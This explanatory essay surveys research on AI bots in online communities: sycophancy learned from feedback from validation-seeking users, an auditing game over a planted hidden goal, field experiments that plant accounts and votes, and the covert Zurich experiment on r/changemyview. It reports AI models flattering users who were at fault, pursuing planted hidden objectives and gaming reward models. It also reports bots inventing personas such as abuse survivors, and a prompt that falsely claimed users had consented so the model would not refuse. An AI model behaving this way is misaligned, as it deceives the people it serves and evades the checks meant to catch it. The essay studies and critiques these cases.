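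They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and members decide who was in the wrong. Members had blamed the poster in half of these posts. Before training, the model told 34% of the blamed posters that they were not at fault. Training without any validation-seeking users left the figure at 34–36%, so training alone did not raise it. The figure rose by three or four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training audience.

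The model became readier to take the author's side, whether the community had found the author at fault or blameless, and it was no worse at telling the two groups apart. Reassurance of authors at fault rose by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong, only slightly less than the 13-point rise when they didn't ask. A minority of users had changed how the model answered everyone, including people who wanted the opposite.

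An operator who trains a bot on user satisfaction might intend it to be kind but end up with one that has a hidden goal of telling people they are right. Standard tests would not necessarily reveal the change. The trained Qwen models scored within about four points of the original on a common test of flattery, and a test of emotional intelligence showed no pattern. The change became visible only when the researchers separated the authors who were at fault from the rest.

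When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, its judgements did not become more accurate. It mostly limited its reassurance to users who wanted it, and it reassured almost all of those users, whether or not they were at fault.

This experiment has a better comparison than El and Zou's and a more thorough human check. Two people labelled 150 replies, and where they agreed, the judging models matched them at least 96% of the time. But the users in training were still simulated, and the main result concerns one small model. Zhang and colleagues also examined models that other teams had released after similar training. Five of the six usable models reassured authors who were at fault more than their original versions did, even when asked to be honest. Those models also differed from the originals in other ways, and a prediction that the researchers had registered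 for two of them held for only one.

Companies already train models for engagement on real platforms. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot used on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where engagement grew over nine months of deployment. Its developers used a reward model, a program trained to score replies as people would. In one version, the new chatbot's replies scored higher 70.7% of the time, but real engagement fell. The chatbot had become better at earning high scores without becoming more appealing to people. The same could happen to a bot trained on El and Zou's simulated readers, and its operator would then have posts with invented figures and no extra likes. Violations of the chatbot's instructions fell by 78%, so training for engagement did not make it less obedient overall, but that figure does not measure whether its replies were true.

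### Goals that somebody else planted

When an operator gets a model from someone else, the supplier, or a person who tampered with the training data, could have given it a goal the operator did not choose. An operator who trains a bot can compare it with the earlier version, but one who gets a model from someone else may have nothing to compare it with.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a hidden goal in a language model and challenged other researchers to find it. Marks's team made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five.

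Those five help to distinguish a goal from a set of habits. Putting chocolate in an omelette has nothing in common with the other planted behaviours except that, according to what the model had learned, reward models favour them all. The simplest explanation is that the model had acquired a general tendency to do whatever would score well. El and Zou ran no comparable test, so their Qwen model might have learned to please readers by any available means, or only to put more numbers in its posts.

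Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had planted. Three received a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth received none. The teams' access to the model also varied. After a period of open investigation, every team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

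One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents that described the errors within 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning located the same documents equally well. In this case, having the data seems to have mattered more than having advanced tools, although the autoencoder, unlike the search, could also link the planted knowledge to a particular recipe.

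Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how four teams compared in one experiment. The task may also have been easier than a real investigation, because a small set of documents explained everything. A goal that developed from reader feedback might leave no such documents. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the planted goal in a larger open model and found that simple tests from outside did not uncover it.

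### What this means for someone who rents a model

An operator who rents a model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. She can read her own instructions to the bot, what it read and what it posted, but not the training data or the model's internal activity. Her position is closest to that of the team without training data, though she may not know, as that team did, that there is something to look for.

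Reading a sample of posts would be a weak safeguard. If a planted goal affected one post in 200, a sample of 50 would have only a 22% chance of containing an example. Even then, the operator might not recognise it, because a single strange recommendation looks like an ordinary mistake. She would have to notice that the same mistake recurred in different conversations and always benefited someone.

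She could ask the model directly. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours, reports that such models often disclose those behaviours when asked, if nobody has trained them not to. A disclosure would therefore be useful, but she could not rule out a hidden goal just because the model denied having one.

Comparing two suppliers' models is probably more informative. If the operator of the hiking bot gave both models the same trail reports and only one kept steering walkers to the paid route, she would have reason to suspect that model. The comparison would fail if the cause were a hidden instruction in the reports, since both models would read it. Posts by other users can steer an agent in the same way. She could check the reports for hidden instructions by comparing the summaries with what a human visitor sees on the trail websites.

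None of these checks replaces access to the training data, which operators who rent a model rarely have. An operator with enough bargaining power could ask the supplier for an independent audit by people who have that access. Even a thorough audit would describe the model only as it was on that day. The supplier can also change its instructions afterwards without changing the model, as happened with Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X.

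## Experiments with people: what planted accounts do to a group

A bot can change a community only if people react to it. The simulations of whole communities had to assume those reactions, but several research teams have tested them directly by planting accounts or votes among real people and comparing those people with similar people who encountered none. Because chance decided who encountered the planted accounts or votes, a clear difference between the two groups is good evidence that they caused it.

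### A stubborn minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them among ten groups. In each round, members met in random pairs, and both partners saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or could see what other pairs were doing. Even so, each group soon settled on a single name.

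The researchers then added confederates, players who were in on the experiment and kept pushing a different name, which brought the groups to 20 to 30 members. In five groups, the confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the ordinary members switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, a difference of one confederate in a group of 24.

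Centola and colleagues explain this abrupt change with a model in which people remember their last dozen or so partners and use whichever name most of them used. Suppose everyone except the confederates still uses the old name. If confederates are 15% of the group, the chance that more than half of someone's last twelve partners were confederates is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches exposes others to the new name, making them more likely to switch too. When the minority is too small, the few converts keep meeting people who use the old name and go back to it, as they did in the experiment. The model correctly predicted 80% of the participants' choices. For large groups, its tipping point is a minority of 24.3%.

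A quarter is much more than the few per cent of bots in Ross and colleagues' simulation, but those bots faced an evenly divided population, while the confederates had to overturn something everybody agreed on. To do the same in a forum with 200 regular members, an operator would need 67 bots that posted as often as the members. But the model depends on how often people encounter the new behaviour, whichever account it comes from. If each bot posted five times as often as a member, 14 bots would account for a quarter of the encounters. This is an extrapolation, because all the players in the experiment took part about equally often.

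There are reasons to expect more resistance on a real forum. The participants had no reason to care what a stranger's face was called, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. Forum members who value courtesy would have less reason to give it up because a quarter of the replies they read were rude. When Centola and colleagues gave their simulated people a bias towards the established name, the tipping point rose only slightly, but they did not test such a bias on real people. They also warn against treating 25% as universal. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* (2018) says that active resistance and competition from other committed minorities can defeat a minority even above the tipping point. No one in the experiment could ban the confederates, whereas a forum moderator would try that first.

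### One early vote

An operator with spare accounts can also use them to vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a single false vote on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment ran from December 2010 to May 2011 (Smithsonian Magazine, *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*) and covered 101,281 comments (MIT News). The researchers gave some new comments one up-vote, gave others one down-vote and left the rest alone. They assigned the votes at random to separate the effect of the vote from the quality of the comment, since good comments may score highly anyway.

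The first person to see a comment with the false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it. This is a relative increase, so if 10 viewers in 100 would have up-voted the comment anyway, about 13 would do so with the false vote. Each viewer who followed the false vote added a genuine one for the next viewer to see, and the comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about voting systems, readers did not correct the manipulation, as these comments did not attract significantly more down-votes than untouched ones.

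This pattern, called herding, could arise in two ways. The false vote might attract different voters, such as people who like to up-vote things that are already popular, or it might change how the same people judge a comment. The researchers could separate these explanations because they observed the same users many times. In his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports little evidence that different kinds of people turned out to vote, but the share of up-votes changed within the groups of users they examined. He concludes that a change of opinion was at least part of the effect. On Reddit, the extra visibility from an early up-vote would add to the effect.

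The false down-votes had no lasting effect on average scores. According to Taylor, some people added their own down-votes while others corrected the score, and the two reactions cancelled out. Readers probably made corrections because they could see that a negative score on a decent comment was unfair to its author, and they could fix it with one click. An undeserved extra point harms nobody in particular, so readers probably feel no need to remove it.

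A planted vote therefore seems more useful for promoting a comment than for burying one. That might not hold on Reddit, where a down-voted comment may drop out of view before anyone corrects its score. The researchers could not name the site for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check how closely its display resembled Reddit's. They also planted only one vote per comment, and fifty votes might have much more or much less than fifty times the effect. An up-vote also doesn't necessarily mean that the voter believes the comment.

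### A rebuke from a stranger

Conduct is harder to change than a vote, but Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, had some success changing it with a one-sentence reply. In August and September 2015, he searched Twitter for white men who had directed an anti-black slur at another user. He excluded men who rarely used offensive language and those who seemed to be joking with friends, which left 242. All except a control group received a reply from an account Munger ran, telling them that this kind of language hurts real people. He calls these accounts bots, though he checked every target by hand.

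Every account sent the same message, but some had the name and cartoon portrait of a white man and others had those of a black man. Some had ten followers or fewer, while others had 500 to 550, most of which Munger had bought.

Only the white persona with many followers produced a clear reduction. In the first week, the men it rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, or nearly two fewer times per man over the week. The difference was 0.16 a day when measured over two weeks and 0.11 over a month. After two months, the effect was no longer significant. The effect of the same words therefore depended on who appeared to have written them, including whether that persona had several hundred fake followers. Anyone could buy the same followers for a persona with a harmful purpose.

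In one case the rebuke backfired. Among the 84 men who displayed a real name or a photograph of themselves, those rebuked by a black persona with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day over the following week than the control group did. Munger had expected the identifiable men to respond better than the anonymous ones. Only about 17 identifiable men were in each of the five conditions, so this result could easily change in a larger experiment. Munger also points out that the men had chosen whether to be anonymous, and those who did might differ in other ways.

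Only three of the 242 men accused the accounts of being bots. The rest presumably believed that a real person had objected, and Munger never told them otherwise. He wanted to find out whether the change spread to the men's followers, but this was too difficult technically. Other users were also unlikely to see the reply, because they had to open the original tweet to find it. The experiment is good evidence that a planted account can change one person's behaviour for a few weeks. It does not show whether other people notice and adjust their own behaviour, as they would have to if a discussion norm were changing.

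### A month of the other side's opinions

Munger's accounts spoke to people only once, but Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested a much longer exposure in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot for a month. The participants knew the bot would retweet 24 messages a day but not what the messages would be about. Democrats got posts from conservative politicians, media organisations and campaigners, and Republicans got posts from liberal ones. Both bots drew on a list of 4,176 political accounts.

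The researchers tested whether hearing from the other side would bring people closer together. Republicans who received the offer instead became more conservative, moving 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale of policy opinions compared with Republicans who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The paper also gives a figure of 0.60 points for Republicans, which is an estimate of the effect on attentive followers. Only 57% of the Republicans who received the offer accepted it, and not all of those paid attention. The researchers therefore in essence attributed the whole group's change to the 53 Republicans, out of 316, who correctly answered every weekly question about the bot's posts. This adjustment is standard, but it assumes that the offer had no effect on anyone else, an assumption the 0.12 figure doesn't require.

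Bail and colleagues could not tell what caused the reaction. Republicans might have disliked the arguments, the prominent people who made them or simply the extra politics. Participants were also paid up to $18 to answer the weekly questions, whereas unpaid users can ignore a bot they disagree with. Later evidence is mixed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month experiment on Facebook in which news from the opposing side made people less hostile towards that side. Hostility is separate from policy opinion, so a person could become friendlier to liberals and more conservative at the same time. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports "scarce boomerang effects", meaning that people seldom moved further away from the view they were shown.

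The result suggests that bot operators can misjudge their influence if they measure only reach. An operator who wanted to move Republicans to the left and counted only followers and retweets would have wrongly thought the liberal bot was working.

### Bots that helped a group

Some planted bots help a group reach its goal. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for a colouring game. Each game had 20 positions linked in a network, and each player chose green, orange or purple. The group won when no two linked players had the same colour. Players could see only the colours of those they were linked to. They had five minutes and earned more the faster they finished.

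Groups often got stuck even though every player was making sensible choices. Suppose two linked players are both orange, and each is also linked to a green player and a purple one. Neither can reduce the number of clashes by changing colour, since any new colour would clash with another neighbour's. The group can get unstuck only if someone makes a choice that looks wrong from their position in the network.

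In most games, the researchers replaced three of the people with bots. The bots normally picked whatever colour caused the fewest clashes, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones, which made nine combinations of randomness and position.

The only combination that clearly helped was having bots choose at random 10% of the time and occupy the best-connected positions. With it, 17 of 20 groups solved the puzzle, compared with 20 of 30 all-human groups, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. Because there were nine combinations, luck alone could produce a result this strong in at least one of them about one time in eight, if the comparisons were independent. A test of all the combinations together gave stronger evidence of an effect, since differences this large would have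 appeared about 2.4% of the time if none of the combinations had mattered.

The bots affected even people they had no link to. Bots that chose at random 10% of the time made the best-connected people more willing to try an awkward colour and made those at the edges steadier, which helped resolve clashes between pairs of humans. Bots that never chose at random made the people around them more rigid, so groups stayed stuck longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled everyone. People were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were noisier, so the most helpful bots were not the ones that left people most satisfied.

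Shirado and Christakis repeated the experiment with another 340 people who knew they were playing with bots and found much the same benefit, so the bots did not need to deceive anyone. In a later experiment with 1,024 people, described in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots influenced who was linked to whom in a game where players could contribute to a common good. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but with these bots it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.

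These games have an outcome that the players want or would all benefit from. A forum arguing about immigration has no such outcome, and its moderators would not know how much randomness would help. But the experiments show that a few simple programs in the right positions can change how people treat one another, including people who never deal with the programs directly. An operator with a harmful goal could look for the same positions.

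### Discussions written with a language model

None of these bots could hold a conversation. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) added a language model to live discussions, but as a writing aid for people, not as a participant. In January 2025, they put 680 Americans into groups of five on a site that resembled Reddit. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

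Some groups had no AI. Each of the other groups had one of four tools, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which every member could use or ignore. The first was a chat window, the second offered ideas for starting a conversation, the third commented on drafts, and the fourth wrote an agreeing, a neutral and a disagreeing reply to choose from. About 25 groups had each tool.

| Tool | Used it at least once | Suspected of using AI | Quality of others' comments, compared with no AI | Rating of replies received, compared with no AI |
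|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8% | – | – |
| Chat | 94.4% | 38.9% | Lower | Lower |
| Conversation starters | 71.7% | 37.7% | Lower | Lower |
| Feedback on drafts | 74.8% | 39.1% | No clear difference | Lower |
| Suggested replies | 64.3% | 43.6% | No clear difference | Slightly higher (weak evidence) |

People wrote more with every tool. The average comment was 28.6 words in the chat groups and 18.8 in the groups without AI. The conversation starters also spread the discussion more evenly among the five members and made comments more likely to get a reply. But the same people gave more dislikes with all four tools, and they didn't rate the comments as better with any tool than in the groups without AI, so a moderator who looked only at comment length, participation and replies would get too favorable a picture of the forum.

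Among the suggested replies, people chose the agreeing one 48.6% of the time and the disagreeing one 21.4% of the time. They preferred agreement more strongly when discussing politics than when discussing cats. If many members of a forum relied on such a tool, open disagreement might become rarer without anyone intending it. The experiment cannot show whether this would happen, because the researchers did not report how often people agreed when they wrote their own replies.

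Suspicion of AI use roughly tripled in the groups that had AI tools. Some of it was probably a response to the writing, which participants described as robotic and generic. But everyone in these groups had an AI tool on the screen and could guess that the others had one too. To separate the two causes, researchers would need groups whose members believed AI was available when it was not. The groups without AI provide an approximate baseline. Their members thought about one in seven of their fellow members was using AI, and they were wrong every time unless someone had secretly opened another program.

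Members with suggested replies drew the most suspicion, yet their groups were the only ones where people rated the replies they received higher than people without AI did. Perhaps readers will tolerate a reply they think a machine wrote if it agrees with them.

Møller and colleagues also argue that AI-assisted comments lowered the quality of the human conversation that followed, even among people who did not use the tool. This would matter for a community with bots, because removing the bots' posts would not undo the damage. But the experiment is not well designed to show this effect, because everyone in a group had access to the tool and those who did not use it had chosen not to. A stronger test would give the tool to two randomly chosen members of each group of five and measure the quality of what the other three wrote.

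These discussions also differ from a forum with covert bots. A person posted every comment, nobody had a hidden goal, and only 13–16% of the comments in the chat groups overlapped directly with the model's text. The results are about people writing with help, so they are more useful for predicting how readers react to a language model's style than for predicting what a persona with something to sell would do.

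### Communities that last for years

Most of these experiments brought strangers together for less than an hour, so participants had no reputations to protect and no friendships or grudges. On a forum, people know who gives good advice and who starts fights. Long-standing members might therefore resist a newcomer who ignores the local manners, but they might also trust a persona that has been giving good advice for two years. A bot cannot build that kind of history in a five-minute game or a ten-minute discussion.

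Payment also changes behaviour. Centola and colleagues paid people to match, and Bail and colleagues paid them to read. Munger's subjects and the voters on the news site were ordinary users who did not know about the experiments, so their reactions are more natural, but both interventions were tiny. A man rebuked every week for a year might reform, or he might learn to ignore the rebukes. Munger found that the effect of one rebuke faded within two months, which is compatible with either outcome.

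The most important omission is probably that people who dislike a forum can leave it. Participants in Møller and colleagues' experiment received their $9.50 fee at the end, so those who found the discussions tedious had a reason to stay that forum members lack. If bots caused an extra 2% of a forum's members to leave each month, a month-long experiment with 300 members would lose six more people, too few to distinguish from ordinary turnover. After three years, just over half of the original members would have left because of the bots. Their replacements would have learned how to behave from whoever remained, including the bots.

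To detect a change that slow, researchers would have to put bots into some communities, leave similar ones alone and follow both for a year or more. They would also have to choose between asking members for consent, which would put them on the lookout for bots, and experimenting on them without their knowledge, as Munger did.

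## A covert field experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers connected with the University of Zurich experimented on members of r/changemyview without telling them. They had language models write comments, posted these from accounts that passed for people, and counted how often the person they replied to acknowledged a change of mind. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, calls this the first large-scale field experiment on how persuasive language models are. Because the members didn't know they were being studied and were arguing about subjects they had picked themselves, the setting was much more natural than a ten-minute discussion among paid strangers.

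r/changemyview has almost four million members. A member posts an opinion, and every direct reply must challenge or question some part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a delta, a publicly visible mark. Moderators enforce civility. They also forbid undisclosed bots and AI-written text, a rule the researchers knowingly broke.

### How the accounts worked

The researchers skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models had not been trained on. They randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The community-aligned condition used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o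 trained on older comments that had won deltas, to teach it the forum's style and unwritten norms.

The models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, and another model selected one through a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked that the winning reply was harmless before it was posted. The researchers did not report how many replies they rejected at this stage.

Each bot argued against whatever the original poster believed, so the bots promoted no common position. Their hidden goal was to win a delta, the award users give to comments that change their view.

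Many of the bots made up personal backgrounds to support their arguments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes one that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another that claimed, in a thread about banning paid surrogacy, to have been a surrogate mother. Others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one wrote "as a Black man" about the Black Lives Matter movement. These comments had all passed the human review, as had one arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

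*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a planned prompt that forbade lying about "facts and real events" but let the model make up a persona with past experiences. This distinction is hard to defend. One bot described a Hispanic wife whose relatives had immigrated legally and were nearly all strict about border control. The relatives were invented, but a reader would take their views as a small piece of evidence about what immigrant families think.

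The researchers misled the subreddit's members, and they also gave a model false information. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for guessing users' personal characteristics stated that the users had given informed consent, so the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. In fact, no user had consented. The most likely reason for including this statement is that the model might otherwise have refused.

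### How many accounts and comments

Published figures for the size of the experiment differ, mostly because they count different things. The Decoder reported the largest figure, 1,783 comments, which together earned 137 deltas. According to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025), the researchers disclosed 34 accounts. Reddit's spam filters had already shadowbanned 21 of them, which hid their posts without notifying them, according to a news report reproduced in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. That left 13 active accounts, which the moderators listed for their members.

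The public archive analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) contained 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, so 251 of the experiment's comments and one of its accounts are missing. This may be because hundreds of the bots' comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the story broke, but nobody has published an exact explanation. The archive also covers five subreddits, so at least a few of the comments were posted outside r/changemyview.

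The numbers in the draft paper are lower still because the researchers wrote it while the experiment was running. They had commented on 1,061 posts by then. After discarding every post that had since been deleted, they analysed 478.

Some of the 1,783 comments may never have had a chance to win a delta, because shadowbans hid them from other users. Reddit's filters caught 62% of the accounts, but spam filters can react to an account's behaviour as well as its writing, so the bans are weak evidence that Reddit recognised the comments as machine-written. The other 13 accounts kept posting until the researchers gave them up.

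### The claimed results

The draft compares the share of the bots' comments that won a delta with the share for people's direct replies. It also ranks each condition against individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" are the members of this group who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Share of regular members with a lower rate | Share of experts with a lower rate |
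|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| People's direct replies | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The researchers summarised this as three to six times the human rate. They also reported that the accounts had collected over 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, and that users "never raised concerns" that AI might be writing the comments. They concluded that networks of AI-driven bots could blend into online communities.

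The researchers withdrew their draft, a short extended abstract, before peer review, so no journal or conference has vetted it. It is still available because Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) linked to a saved copy.

The experiment randomly assigned posts to one of three ways of writing a comment, so the comparisons among the three are the most trustworthy part of the results. Personalisation improved results by only 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way if the 478 posts were split about equally. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics, which later caused much of the anger, may have brought no benefit.

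The community-aligned comments won deltas only about half as often as the others. A bot trained to sound like the forum's successful members was less persuasive than one given only the post. Imitating a community may be a poor way to win it over, but the choice of model could also account for the difference, because the community-aligned comments all came from one retrained model, while the others came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1.

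### Were the bots more persuasive than people?

The comparison with people is much weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to be answered by a bot or a person. The human figure is an average over all direct replies by people, including one-line remarks and replies that arrived after the original poster had gone offline. If a post draws forty replies and the poster awards one delta, the rate is 2.5%, however good the best reply was. The bots' comments were long and prompt. Half of those in the archive run to 226 words or more, and the researchers posted most of them within an hour or so of choosing them. They reported that the results held up when they allowed for how quickly each comment appeared, but they did not publish those figures.

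A fairer test would match each bot comment with human comments of similar length from the same thread, posted at about the same time. The rankings make the comparison somewhat fairer, since people who post 30 comments a year are presumably more serious than occasional commenters. But members choose which posts to answer, and experts may prefer the difficult ones.

The researchers' scoring favored the human commenters in one respect. They credited a person's reply with a delta if the post's author awarded one at any point in the conversation that followed, even if the first comment had not been enough.

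The deleted posts are a more serious problem, because the researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on. An author who stays to argue is probably more likely to award a delta than one whose post is deleted. The researchers did not state whether the human average also excludes deleted posts. If it includes them, the comparison favors the bots for reasons unrelated to their writing. In the worst case, where the deleted posts produced no deltas, counting all 1,061 posts would lower the bots' rate from 14.6% to 6.6%, assuming the conditions were equal in size.

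The final totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments give a similar figure of 7.7%, about half the average in the draft. That is still nearly three times the human rate, and shadowbanned comments may have lowered it. So the bots probably earned deltas more often than the average reply did, but the "six times" and "99th percentile" claims depend on choices that nobody outside the team has been able to check.

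Willison also points out that the bots could invent whatever personal history suited the argument, whereas most people argue from their own experience. The experiment might therefore have shown only that debaters who invent personal stories beat those who don't, whether they are machines or people. People lie on Reddit too, but they would have to lie very often to match the bots. To test this, the researchers could have added a condition that barred the models from inventing a persona. If the models had earned deltas at the same rate in that condition, Willison's explanation would have been ruled out.

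### What a delta measures

A delta is a better sign of persuasion than an up-vote because the original poster has to concede a point in public, but the concession can be anything from a small qualification to a complete reversal. The researchers give the example of a discussion about paying teachers more if their subject is hard to staff. The poster awards one delta with thanks for pointing out neglected factors, and another after agreeing that all teachers should earn more, but doesn't say in either message that the original proposal was wrong.

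Nobody asked the original posters a week later what they believed. They also came to the forum because they were prepared to reconsider their views, so they are not typical of people who argue about politics online. Alpert and Adams note that the study did not control for the way the forum rewards giving and receiving deltas, or for trolls and other bots.

Some of the posters that the researchers' accounts argued with may also have been bots. Jaidka and Ahmed recount that, after the disclosure, members asked how the researchers could know they had been arguing with people. If some posters were bots, the deltas they awarded are not evidence about human minds. This would affect the comparison with human commenters less, because those commenters were replying to the same kinds of posters. It would matter a good deal, however, if bots were especially likely to reward text written by other language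 models.

At least one reader did suspect something, contrary to the claim that nobody did. Logan MacGregor, a volunteer moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that before he joined the team he had taken one of the accounts for a bot. He suspected a foreign disinformation campaign, but he could not make the account's comments fit that theory and did not report it. The forum's rules may have kept others quiet. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to assure members that Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing fake accounts under that post. If members normally hesitate to call one another fake, a lack of accusations is weak evidence that nobody was suspicious.

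### What the bots wrote

Jaidka and Ahmed used the language model Llama 3.3 to label each of the 1,532 archived comments for its use of identity, its stance towards the other person, its appeals to authority and its reasoning errors. The archive does not record which condition each comment belonged to, so the results combine all three.

They found identity claims or references in 67.2% of comments. In 42.9% of comments, the bot adopted an invented identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of abuse. In 46.1%, it "targeted" an identity, which is supposed to mean that it referred to characteristics of the person it was answering. But the published examples of targeting include mentions of teenagers, American tourists and Eastern religions, none of which need describe that person. It is hard to argue about society without naming groups of people, so the 42.9% figure is more informative.

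The bots disagreed with the other person in 93.3% of comments. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with human comments on the forum, which agree and disagree about equally often, but their human figures come from other studies, not from the threads the bots joined. The forum requires every direct reply to a post to dispute something in it, while replies further down may simply agree. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, which suggests that the bots mostly posted one direct reply and left. A person who did the same would also disagree nearly every time. The bots were conciliatory as well, conceding something or partly agreeing in 72.6% of comments.

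The difference in authority claims is harder to explain away. The bots appealed to outside sources in 74.8% of comments and to first-hand experience in 64.7%. In the studies of human comments, most comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on sources. Jaidka and Ahmed consider a comparison within the same threads the next step.

Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract misleadingly names confirmation bias first among the especially common reasoning errors. The model found it in only 24.4% of comments, making it fifth of eight. The most frequent error, at 43.8%, was judging how common something is by a vivid example. None of these figures has a human comparison, and people on debating forums also like to use vivid examples. Two people checked the labels and agreed with the model about 95% of the time, but Jaidka and Ahmed treat that accuracy as an upper bound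 because they had revised their definitions using the same 400 cases.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they finished collecting data. They apologised for breaking the rule, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also pointed out that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a person had checked every comment. According to Administrata, they called the number of comments "very modest". In their draft, they justify the experiment on scientific grounds, arguing that many earlier studies relied on paid online workers who knew they were being observed.

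The moderators told members about the experiment in a post on 26 April and said they would have refused permission for it. They argued that the lack of earlier field experiments did not justify this one, noting that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving anyone who had not consented. They asked for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished, because they thought publication would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments. They also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics committee, which had authorised arguments based on people's values.

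The moderators went too far in claiming that the research showed nothing new. OpenAI's method used downloaded discussions, so it could not show how a live author would respond. But the moderators' objection to the researchers' main excuse is sound, because people can consent to an experiment without knowing whether their partner is a machine. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all the participants gave informed consent, and none were told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also describes persuasion experiments in which everyone had consented. Some questions can be studied even when participants know which partner is a machine. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that their bot broadened the range of arguments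 when participants knew it was an AI. The University of Zurich's political science department helped fund that study.

Asking for consent does make the setting less natural. A forum could limit this effect by agreeing in advance that some comments over the next few months might come from an AI, though members would still be more watchful than usual. r/changemyview would have refused. That would have been inconvenient for the researchers, but one purpose of asking a community is to find out whether it objects. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they do help researchers who approach them first.

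The university's position changed as the criticism grew. At first its ethics committee formally warned the principal investigator but defended publication, saying the project yielded "important insights" and the risks were minimal. The university later told 404 Media that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Such advice is not binding in Zurich, so the researchers' statement in their draft that the committee had approved the study was incomplete.

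The university also disclaimed responsibility. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its staff or students worked on the project while it was running. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's warning to the principal investigator and its opinion on whether to publish.

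Outside critics were harsher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in another Swiss canton, told Swissinfo that the science was dubious and that "bad science is bad ethics". If the value of the findings excuses the deception, as the researchers argued, then the missing comparison groups are an ethical failing as well as a technical one. The researchers exposed people to invented stories of abuse in a study that could not establish whether the bots argued better than people did.

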